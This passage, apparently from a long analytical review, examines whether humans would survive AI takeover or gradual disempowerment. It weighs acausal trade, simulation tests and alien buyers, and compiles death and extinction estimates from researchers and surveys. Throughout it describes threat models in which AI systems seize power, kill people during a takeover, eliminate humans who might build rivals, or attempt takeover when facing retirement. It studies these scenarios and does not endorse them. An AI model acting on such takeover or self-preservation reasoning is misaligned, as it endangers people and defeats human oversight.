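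AI that did most work better and more cheaply would gradually end the dependence of firms and the state on people. A firm that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose customers to one that didn't. Workers would lose wages and, with them, their influence as customers. Fewer young people would train for jobs that machines were about to take, which would make the machines harder to replace. The state would collect its taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens. Voters might try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies would have the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

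Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments while nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the world is very rich. Neither outcome requires theft. Families who rented their farms would not survive absolute disempowerment, though those who owned them might.

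This is a problem for Hanson's comparison with retirement. Retired people are safe in most countries partly because they vote, because younger people love them, and because everyone hopes to grow old. AIs might have none of these reasons to look after humans. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of what happens when a state can fund itself without taxing its workers. Norway has treated its citizens very well, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers have left most of theirs poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for workers. But Norway's officials, judges and soldiers are still Norwegians, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in those jobs too.

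Few responses have been published so far. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts the scenario as one route to catastrophe, in which people lose paid work and then cannot afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come late in the process, by making sure that people's needs are still met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. The objection is fair about timing, since people would keep their bargaining power if progress stopped while the economy still needed them. It does less to weaken the claim about what happens once nobody needs them.

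Salib and Goldstein give a reason to doubt that this point would come soon. When machines make most goods very cheap, the work that still needs people can take up a larger share of spending, as services did when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. People would keep earning wages for as long as such work existed.

Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could plausibly end in extinction, partly because human flourishing needs substantial resources in global terms. By some estimates, successors could keep humans alive with a billionth of their resources or less, but these estimates count everything a civilisation could eventually reach in space. While the economy is still confined to Earth, people's needs are a large part of the total, and farming alone covers nearly half of the planet's habitable land. The pressure to push people aside would be greatest in that early period.

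### How long promises to the weak have lasted

If AI successors promised to leave humans a territory or respect their property, they might not keep the promise. Between 1778 and 1871, the United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 came after the Lakota and their allies had forced the army to abandon its forts in their territory. It reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before they could give up any land. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took them with the signatures of about a tenth of the men.

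The courts gave little help at the time. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break such treaties on its own authority. Between 1887 and 1934, a policy of dividing reservations into private plots and selling the surplus helped reduce Native American land from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Settlers who bought the land still trusted their own deeds, the opposite of what Assadi's argument would predict.

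Some promises did regain legal force much later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, but they refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2020 the Court ruled that a large area of Oklahoma, promised to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s, was still a reservation for purposes of criminal law. Native Americans also survived as peoples. The census counted about 237,000 of them in 1900, after centuries of disease, war and removal, and 3.7 million people identified only as Native American in 2020.

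Like humans under AI successors, the Sioux faced a more powerful society that kept good order among its own members. They got their best terms when they could still fight, and lost them when they no longer could and the land turned out to be valuable. Later events are a poorer guide, because Native Americans could learn the settlers' law, become citizens and appeal to the conscience of people much like themselves. Humans might have no such influence over AI successors. Another difference favours humans. Settlers wanted the land Native Americans lived on, and the federal government often failed to restrain them, whereas successors could find nearly all their resources elsewhere and might control their own members much better.

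Nature reserves resemble a human preserve more closely, because the inhabitants have no say. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments shrank or abolished a protected area or weakened its rules. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and relaxed the rules on another 1.7 million. Industrial development, such as mining and drilling, prompted 62 per cent of the cases.

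These figures are better than one might expect from the history of the treaties. The area that lost protection altogether equals less than 3 per cent of the roughly 20 million square kilometres of land that governments protected in 2018. But most of the world's reserves are only a few decades old, and they have human defenders who vote, sue and enjoy visiting them, whereas a preserve for humans would need defenders among the AI successors.

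The protection would also need to last far longer than any park has. If a promise has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it lasts a century on average, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of failure below one in a million. No human institution has shown anything like that reliability. AIs might do better, since they could copy a commitment exactly into each new generation and check one another for changes, but humans would have no way to confirm that they were doing this.

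## Could other civilisations give successors a reason to spare humans?

The argument that indifferent successors would kill everyone depends on nobody else rewarding them for sparing humans. Humans who had lost power would have little to offer, but another civilisation might reward the successor on their behalf. The reward could come from aliens whom the successor meets later, a civilisation that it never meets but can predict, or someone running a simulation in which the successor unknowingly lives. In every case, whoever offers the reward has to exist, care about these particular humans, and be able to give the successor more than it loses by sparing them. The successor also has to reason in a way that takes the reward into account.

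Other civilisations could offer a successor little in return for sparing humans, since a patient successor might give up only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by doing so. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that when so little is at stake, even odd arguments for cooperation become quite strong, though Nate Soares thinks most of them fail.

### Selling humans to aliens

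A successor spreading through space might meet aliens who collect or pity intelligent species and offer a star in exchange for humanity. A successor that wanted only to make paperclips (the usual example of a goal with no human value) would accept. If it foresaw such offers, it would have a reason to keep humans, or a record of them, from the start. This requires only planning ahead, and Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them. One willing buyer within reach would be enough, even if most aliens were indifferent to humans.

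That buyer is probably a long way off. David Matolcsi, who defends a more elaborate form of the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), puts the nearest expanding aliens at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken Earth. Two civilisations that far apart, expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years. Even a very patient successor, for which a reward loses half its value with every 58,000 years of delay, would halve the value of the aliens' payment about 860 times over that period. The sale can therefore motivate only a successor that hardly discounts the future.

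Aliens would also increase the loss from waiting, because they would claim territory while the successor held back. Matolcsi estimates that with neighbours at that distance, a year's delay could lose up to one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources, about fifty times the loss in an empty universe. At that rate, a month's delay would lose nearly a billionth.

Even a patient successor might not need to keep people alive to have something to sell. Scans of everyone would weigh very little, so it could scan the population, take the planet and sell the scans. Soares therefore thinks it fair to say that the AI "kills us all", with a caveat about aliens who might buy the scans. Carl Shulman objected to this wording in a comment on Soares's essay. He said most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the cosmos, so telling them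 they will almost certainly die is misleading if it isn't true. Soares replied that people warn one another about lethal dangers without mentioning possible afterlives. His reply is reasonable if the aliens buy scans, but not if their offer leads the successor to leave people alive on Earth.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that can never communicate or affect each other. Each side does its part only if it predicts that the other would do the same. The partners might live too far apart for any signal to travel between them, or in different branches of reality under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.

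If humans can align AI at all, they have presumably done so in some branches. People there could study the kinds of AI that might have defeated them, and make paperclips for an AI that they predict would spare the humans in its own branch. A paperclip-making AI in a branch where humans lost could predict this offer. Leaving Earth alone would then increase the total number of paperclips across branches, although the AI would never see the extra ones.

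Both sides gain from the trade because they value planets differently. The AI cares only how many paperclips it can make, so one planet is as good to it as another. But many humans would give up ten spare planets in a branch where things went well to save everyone on Earth in a branch where things went badly.

The successor has to care about what exists in places it can't reach. It also has to treat its own decision as settling what an accurate predictor would have predicted. An AI that followed causal decision theory would judge actions only by their effects and wouldn't treat its decision this way, so it would expect nothing in return for sparing humans.

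Ryan Greenblatt gave deliberately cautious numbers in the discussion under Matolcsi's essay. Suppose evolved species, as opposed to AIs that overthrew their makers, control 1 per cent of all resources across the branches and spend a millionth of this on rewarding AIs that spare their makers. For a successor, this is like a 1 per cent chance of a reward worth a millionth of everything it owns, so the expected reward is a hundred-millionth of its resources. If sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, the successor can expect to get back ten times what it gives up.

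| Share of resources that payers control | Share of this that they spend | Expected reward | Reward compared with a loss of one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 millionth | 10 billionths | 10 times as large |
| 0.01% | 1 millionth | 0.1 billionths | A tenth as large |
| 0.01% | 1 thousandth | 100 billionths | 100 times as large |

The second and third rows are variations on Greenblatt's numbers. The offer fails if evolved species rarely keep control, unless those that do are generous enough to make up for it.

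### How rare are the survivors?

Soares thinks that branches in which today's humans survive may be far too rare. Somebody who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success need not believe that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches. An engineer who can't remember a bridge's weight limit might give it an even chance of carrying a lorry, yet the bridge will hold in almost every branch or in almost none. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that a doomed humanity would have needed 75 quantum coin tosses to go its way in order to succeed. Branches where they all did would be outnumbered by about 4 × 10²² to one. That exceeds the roughly 10²¹ stars within reach, so even if the survivors offered every star they had, it would come to less than one star for each doomed branch.

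Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that the coin tosses could have happened decades ago. Quantum chance affects which children people conceive, so a branch that split off fifty years ago would now contain different researchers and politicians. They added that Soares himself works on AI safety. If his birth depended on this kind of chance and lowered the risk by even one part in ten billion, success can't be as rare as he suggested. Soares agreed that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if they had happened fifty years ago, but doubted they would be enough today.

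Soares also raised a difficulty with relying on survivors from branches that split off earlier. Survivors whose branch split off last year would see today's humans as almost themselves, but he thinks hardly any such survivors exist. Survivors from a branch that split off in 1900 might be more common, but they would have an enormous number of other doomed populations to rescue and no special attachment to this one.

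Greenblatt's answer is a kind of mutual insurance, which doesn't depend on attachment. Three civilisations on different planets, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to AI, could agree that any civilisation that keeps control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers. The agreement would cut each civilisation's chance of being killed from one in two to one in eight, because its people would die only if all three lost control. Each civilisation would want to join if it cared a lot about survival and the payment were small.

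Soares compared humanity to a smoker with a throat tumour who asks to join an insurance pool. More competent civilisations could work out that they were at little risk and decline to cover those at greater risk. He also expects failures to be correlated, because alignment may be too hard for nearly everyone in the pool. Greenblatt replied that civilisations would want to be bound by the agreement before they learned how competent they were. He also thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9 per cent of civilisations in humanity's position would fail. If one in a thousand succeeded, covering the other 999 at a billionth of its resources each would take only about a millionth of its resources.

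The pool seems to have enough resources if failures are no more correlated than that, but it is much less clear that a successor could work this out in time. Greenblatt notes that sparing humans demands the most from an AI during and just after the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting distant civilisations.

### A test inside a simulation

Matolcsi hopes to influence AIs that wouldn't follow such reasoning. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and says Bostrom discussed it briefly in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Christiano had also suggested simulating AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and rewarding those that behave kindly.

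In Matolcsi's proposal, a humanity that has aligned AI runs many simulations of societies about to build AI. When an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a rival, avoid harming people, and alter its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, whereas an AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

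The AI has to alter its code before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real, because an AI that already knew it lived in the real world would have no reward to gain by binding itself. An AI that bound itself early would stay bound after learning the truth, and so would protect humans even with no simulators watching.

Suppose sparing humans takes one planet. If p is the AI's probability of being in such a test, it expects to gain 10p planets by passing and to lose 1 − p planets by sparing real people without reward. It should try to pass if p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi accepts that the AI may lose much more than a planet through delay, and says the simulators should then raise the reward to match. He suggests they might offer about one part in ten million to outweigh a loss of one part in a hundred million. This is again about ten times the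 loss, so the threshold stays at about 9 per cent.

An AI might reach 9 per cent if it thought that many human-like civilisations succeed and run these tests. Matolcsi published his essay partly so that a future AI might read it and conclude that many do. He concedes that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of imaginary simulators, as many shrewd politicians would.

Soares thinks the simulations add nothing. An AI that wants paperclips across all of reality cares how many paperclips the simulators will make in total, and running a trillion copies of the test doesn't increase that total. An AI that cares about its own experiences would count the copies, but Soares says it would regard the scheme as a threat, and that sane agents ignore threats to avoid encouraging them. Matolcsi answers that he would reward good behaviour and make sure that no simulated AI regretted existing.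 His answer is convincing for the offer of ten planets, but less so for his separate offer to AIs that mainly want to survive, because the simulators would switch off at least three-quarters of those that needlessly harmed people.

An AI that had won control could also run simulations of its own and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks it would have little reason to, because the rewards would use far more resources than the simulations, and an AI that values every planet equally gains nothing by giving up ten to secure one.

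Soares and Matolcsi moved closer to agreement after Matolcsi proposed a bet. Soares had argued that civilisations rewarding AIs for sparing their creators couldn't tell which AIs had really arisen, and would waste resources on the far larger number that merely might have. Matolcsi persuaded him that these civilisations could wait until a real species in their territory was about to build a dangerous AI, then watch what the AI did. Soares withdrew the objection, but said that civilisations in that position had no need to hide and could introduce themselves and buy the species for a star, which is again the sale to aliens. He still expects the buyers' motives to be strange more often than kind, though he now accepts that the share acting on something like an insurance contract is not vanishingly small. Matolcsi would still use some simulations to influence AIs that can see no friendly aliens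 nearby.

### Better uses and worse buyers

A civilisation able to save humans might prefer to use the resources for itself. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so its inhabitants would lose by giving up part of it to preserve people elsewhere. Matolcsi thinks a minority of willing donors would be enough. He also finds it inconsistent to warn parents that AI will kill their children while refusing to use a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

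He may not keep his own promise. One reader compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comics and action figures. People who had survived the arrival of superintelligence would no longer fear for their families, and might think ten planets a lot to give up for one. They could also rescue humans with fewer resources by reconstructing them in a simulation than by compensating the AI that was about to kill them. The people on Earth would still die, so this would save them only if being copied counts as survival.

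Other parties might also make offers for Earth. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker here turns Earth into staples. Matolcsi doubts that many parties would want this particular planet as much as humans do. Greenblatt allows that some aliens might offer a great deal to use humans in their rituals, but notes that a successor can copy scanned minds using very few resources, so a party that wants humans treated kindly needn't offer more than the others. Copying would also let a cruel party obtain human minds without offering more than the kind one.

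Acausal trade could also reward harm. A successor that spares humans because someone distant will reward it might also torment them for a reward. Those offering rewards could become targets themselves, because if they are known to honour bargains with parties they can only predict, those parties have a reason to threaten something terrible unless they receive a share. One reader warned Matolcsi against making unnecessarily strong commitments, because acausal trade could turn out to be frightening. He agreed and narrowed his commitment. He now promises to contribute only if no serious new objection appears, and he thinks nobody should make firmer promises until people understand how to deal with this kind of blackmail.

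## How likely are humans to survive the loss of control?

AI successors would need very few resources to keep humans alive, and several motives might lead them to do it. Many people could still die, some of them before any successor was secure enough to spare anyone. But extinction needs more explanation than mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances and can adapt to disasters, so an argument for extinction has to show why nobody anywhere would survive.

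### What could kill people when sparing them is cheap

The takeover itself may be violent. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill more people, because they would find it harder to win without killing. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that weak systems might threaten mass killing to make humans back down, and then carry out the threat. An AI with most but not all of the power might also kill people to keep what it had.

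Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would usually help an AI take control. Coups tend to kill a small fraction of a country's people, and an AI that killed millions early on would provoke a fiercer response than one that gained influence quietly. It might also need human allies for a while. Commenters on his notes for Redwood Research reply that a general who seizes power wants people to rule over, whereas an AI doesn't need any. Greenblatt answers that rulers who live off minerals also need few citizens. But those rulers still need foreign buyers, who may refuse to trade with a mass murderer, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. It is also unclear whether killing 90 per cent of people would give an AI a better chance of winning than killing 30 per cent.

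Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from mass deaths, even if the system that eventually takes control would not. A respondent to *quick polls on agi doom*, a small survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, notes that companies usually retire AI models quickly. A model facing retirement might attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

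Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that got even a few days ahead of its rivals could take a much larger share of resources, so it might not slow down to spare humans. Soares expects less conflict of this kind because he thinks a single AI could win too quickly for a long fight over resources.

Soares argues that successors might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks humans would pose this problem mainly to weak AIs. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

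An impatient successor might refuse to wait even a month for people to reach safety. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An AI that wants its rewards soon gains less from spending years seizing power, and has more reason to accept a deal humans offer now.

Some AIs could want to harm humans or alter them beyond recognition, though Greenblatt thinks this unlikely. An AI might also harm humans to carry out a threat against someone else who cares about them.

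### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate for Redwood Research applies to a hostile takeover, in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. He excludes cases where AIs acquire power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain, and cases where uploads or other digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of power.

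He counts uploaded people as dead if they would object on reflection to having been uploaded. He also counts as dead anyone whom the AIs change, without informed consent, into an extremely different person or in a way that the person would consider as bad as dying. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead in this sense within 300 years. If successors kept humans in a preserve for 301 years and then destroyed it, he would count the outcome as survival. People who consent to uploading also count as survivors, but simulated humans whom an AI creates later, with no real connection to anyone now alive, do not.

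He gives an 85 per cent chance that successors have a small motivation to keep humans alive and a 20 per cent chance that such a motivation isn't enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that successors would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for humans, which would outweigh most impatience or racing. This lowers the 20 per cent chance of failure to 15 per cent and raises the overall chance of success to about 72 per cent. Successors might also not want a fast industrial expansion, which improves the odds slightly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

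Greenblatt doesn't explain how he divides the 25 per cent. But 15 per cent is also the chance that successors have no motivation to spare anyone, and he accepts that everyone would probably die in that case.

Hostility adds perhaps an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The three chances of extinction combine to about 22 per cent if they are independent, but he puts the total at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, not the most likely death toll.

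The next table changes one input at a time. It assumes that the three causes are independent and that successors with no motivation to spare humans kill everyone. It also assumes that when expansion or hostility kills many people but not everyone, 70% die, as Greenblatt's figures for expansion imply.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
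| Small motivation is 50% likely, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| Small motivation is 12.5% likely | 89% | 93% |
| Both figures for the takeover itself double | 27% | 67% |
| Both figures for hostility double | 26% | 54% |
| Small motivation is twice as likely to be insufficient | 22% | 55% |

The chance of a small motivation matters most by far. The third row sets it to the middle of the 10 to 15 per cent range that a commenter gave as the most he could accept, which makes extinction almost as likely as Soares and Yudkowsky believe. Violence during the takeover affects the number of deaths much more than the chance of extinction. If the takeover killed nobody, the expected share of people killed would fall from half to about a third, but the chance of extinction would fall only from 22 to 18 per cent.

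Greenblatt later gave more pessimistic estimates in replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, where a copy of his Redwood Research notes was posted. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be about 32 per cent.

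He said much of this change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. A commenter had argued that an AI might upload people without asking because it expected them to approve after a month's thought, and that most people today would still consider this closer to death than survival. Greenblatt thinks successors who wanted to respect people's wishes would probably keep them physically alive, since that takes few extra resources. Another commenter suggested that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded and traded to aliens. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore report quite different chances of extinction.

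### Is a partial catastrophe likely?

Greenblatt's calculation implies that about a third of people die even when humanity survives. John Clark Levin, a researcher who replied to Greenblatt's notes, considers such partial outcomes unlikely. He argues that if the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that a society's defences hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

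He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most such accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. He writes that when current models defy people, they have often lapsed into a deluded or openly malicious persona, and that a much more capable system might do the same.

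The comparison with aircraft is weak evidence, because everyone in a cabin suffers the same crash, while humanity is spread over a planet and a disaster can kill many people without killing everyone. The Black Death, for example, killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europeans. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, at least while humans can still threaten the AI. It is weaker once successors hold all the power, because they could then put people in shelters whether or not those people resisted.

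Levin estimates a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. He concludes that about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover. The arithmetic works if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 0.89. Bloodless takeovers would then fall within the 63 per cent, so his 89 per cent may depend partly on leaving out the takeovers that people would be most likely to survive. The remnant in a zoo would also count as succession without extinction, so 29 per cent is an upper limit on his estimate of the chance of extinction.

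### Other estimates

In September 2026, Soares told Scripps News that he considers "literally everyone on the planet dying" the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Neither he nor Yudkowsky bases this on a separate estimate of what happens after a takeover. They argue in their book that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone.

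*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's probability of "doom" as above 95 per cent and Christiano's as 46 per cent, but warns that people use the word for extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Christiano's figure, from 2023, is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent. These estimates imply that most people would survive in half of the cases where AI takes over.

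| Source | Estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions die | AI takeover |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% that more than 99% die; 33% that everyone does | Takeover by misaligned AI |
| Greenblatt, revising those figures | 40% that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% do | Takeover by misaligned AI |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% extinction; 50% expected deaths | Hostile takeover of effectively all power |
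| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | At most 10–15% that AIs care even slightly | Hostile takeover |
| Soares | Extinction is the most likely outcome | Not stated; the book assumes that somebody builds superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky | "Doom" above 95% | Not stated |
| Levin | About 89% expected deaths | Takeover, apparently leaving out bloodless ones |

Greenblatt's two earlier sets of figures count people as survivors if an AI freezes their brains and revives them later. They also leave out cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but doesn't continue human civilisation, so humanity could die out without the AI killing anyone.

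Unconditional forecasts of extinction also depend on how likely AI systems are to take control. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That forecast alone is not enough to determine how likely he thinks humans are to survive a takeover. If extinction can come only through a takeover, a 10 per cent chance of extinction could mean a 40 per cent chance of takeover with extinction following a quarter of the time, or a takeover chance just above 10 per cent with extinction following nearly every time.

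News coverage often merges the risk of extinction with the risk of losing control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Although the headline is about extinction, the quote is about loss of control, and Christiano gave very different figures for the two in 2023.

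### What surveys and forecasts can add

The largest surveys of AI researchers don't separate the two outcomes either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected AI to kill everyone could have given the same answer as one who expected people to live comfortably under permanent AI rule. The research group AI Impacts asked about the same pair of outcomes in December 2024. It published the results in September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people it contacted replied.

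The poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had separate questions on mass loss of life and on disempowerment without it, both given artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The median answers were equal, but only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven answered the second. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered a different question did not consider disempowerment to be doom. One respondent gave 15 per cent to mass death and 60 per cent to disempowerment without it, which implies that if either happened, most people would live in about four out of five cases.

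Another reader of *quick polls on agi doom* objected that the scenarios in between, such as keeping a thousand people on a space station, are unstable. This reader argued that people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. This argument is close to Levin's view, but it assumes that nobody with power wants to keep them alive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than 10 per cent of the people alive to die within five years. The forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses. They don't measure who is in control, since a war fought with AI weapons under human command could qualify and a bloodless takeover would not. Sudden extinction would also qualify, so no expert could consistently give it a higher probability than this catastrophe. Users of the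 prediction site Metaculus estimate the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three-fifths of that chance to AI.

| Survey or forecast | Outcome | Result | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Nothing |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | Median 10%, mean 18% | Nothing |
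| Effective Altruism Forum, December 2025 | Mass loss of life | Median 15% | AGI |
| Effective Altruism Forum, December 2025 | Disempowerment without mass loss of life | Median 15% | AGI |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI | Nothing |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% | Slow AI progress |
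| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 10% | Rapid AI progress |

The American public seems to distinguish somewhat between losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 63 per cent thought AI was likely to escape human control and 53 per cent thought it was likely to destroy humanity. At least 10 per cent must therefore have considered loss of control likely but not destruction. These figures measure how many people hold each view and can't be converted into a probability of survival.

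### Why the estimates don't fit a handover

Most of the estimates that separate loss of control from death assume a hostile takeover. The poll on disempowerment given AGI comes closest to covering a handover, because its author suggested that respondents also consider gradual disempowerment, but very few people answered it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat gradual disempowerment as a separate path but give no probability for it.

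Removing the takeover from Greenblatt's calculation leaves an 18 per cent chance of extinction, but this would be a poor estimate for a handover because the other inputs would also change. AIs that humans had chosen as rulers might care about people far more than AIs that had rebelled. If humans lost control without anyone choosing it, perhaps no one would ever decide whether to keep humans alive. People could lose access to land and food over several generations, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the decline might take longer than Greenblatt's 300 years. He excludes most peaceful transfers by definition, so we can't tell from his numbers whether they would be safer.

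### How much weight the numbers can bear

All these figures are judgements, because nobody has observed a civilisation losing control to AI. Greenblatt's own estimates vary. In one comment he gave roughly a 50 per cent chance that AIs would be kind enough to want humans alive. In another he gave a 35 per cent chance that they would care enough to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keeping humans alive. He put the chance that trade would motivate them to do the same at 75 per cent, but only if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for a different outcome.

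Surveys combine many such judgements but don't remove the weaknesses they share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys have well-documented biases and that their results vary substantially with the wording of the questions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Researchers can test some parts of the argument, such as whether models sacrifice anything for people and whether they try to escape control. The final probabilities are much harder to check, because a forecast of what follows a takeover can be scored only if a takeover happens and someone survives it.

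## Does survival satisfy those who want humanity to continue?

A forecaster who predicts that humans will survive a takeover is usually judging survival by how many people are alive. Many people who object to succession care about more than that number. They don't want anyone killed during the takeover, and they want today's children to have grandchildren with something worthwhile to do. Successors could easily satisfy some of these wishes but not others.

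### Killing and dying out

The survival of the species answers the objection that succession would kill people only if the transition kills no one, because the objection is about individuals. If successors kill a man and spare his neighbours, their survival does not answer the objection to killing him. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, about 35 per cent of people die in the cases where humanity survives, or 2.8 billion of today's eight billion.

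Humanity could end even if the transition kills no one. The table starts with eight billion people and assumes that everyone has children as part of a couple, with 30 years between generations.

| What happens | People killed | Alive after 300 years | Alive after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover spares ten million people, and couples have two children | Nearly 8 billion | 10 million | 10 million |
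| Successors kill nobody but prevent all births | None | None | None |
| Successors kill nobody, and couples have one child | None | 8 million | None |
| Successors kill nobody, and couples have two children | None | 8 billion | 8 billion |

Someone who objected only to killing would object to the first case, in which humanity survives, but not to the next two, in which it ends.

Successors who prevented births would still wrong the people who wanted children. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists measures intended to prevent births within a group alongside killing its members. But the one-child case needs no force. Couples might stop at one child because life had become so pleasant without a second, and humanity would die out over a thousand years without anyone suffering what a murdered or sterilised person suffers. If that outcome is bad, the reason must be something other than harm to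 individuals.

A lasting preserve would probably need to limit births, because successors can support humans with few resources only if the population stops growing. A limit of two children per couple would not threaten humanity's survival, but it would feel much tighter if the successors also cured ageing. Ten million people who live for 80 years can have about 125,000 births a year without their population growing. If they died only in accidents, at a rate of one in 10,000 a year, they could have only 1,000. Couples could still have two children on average, but most would wait thousands of years for them.

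Some successionists agree that killing people to make way for AI would be wrong, but still support succession. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a group who are "explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction" yet open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. They could approve of a last generation that died childless and content. Anyone who disagrees with them has to think that something is lost when humanity ends, even if nobody is worse off.

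### Attachment to one's own kind

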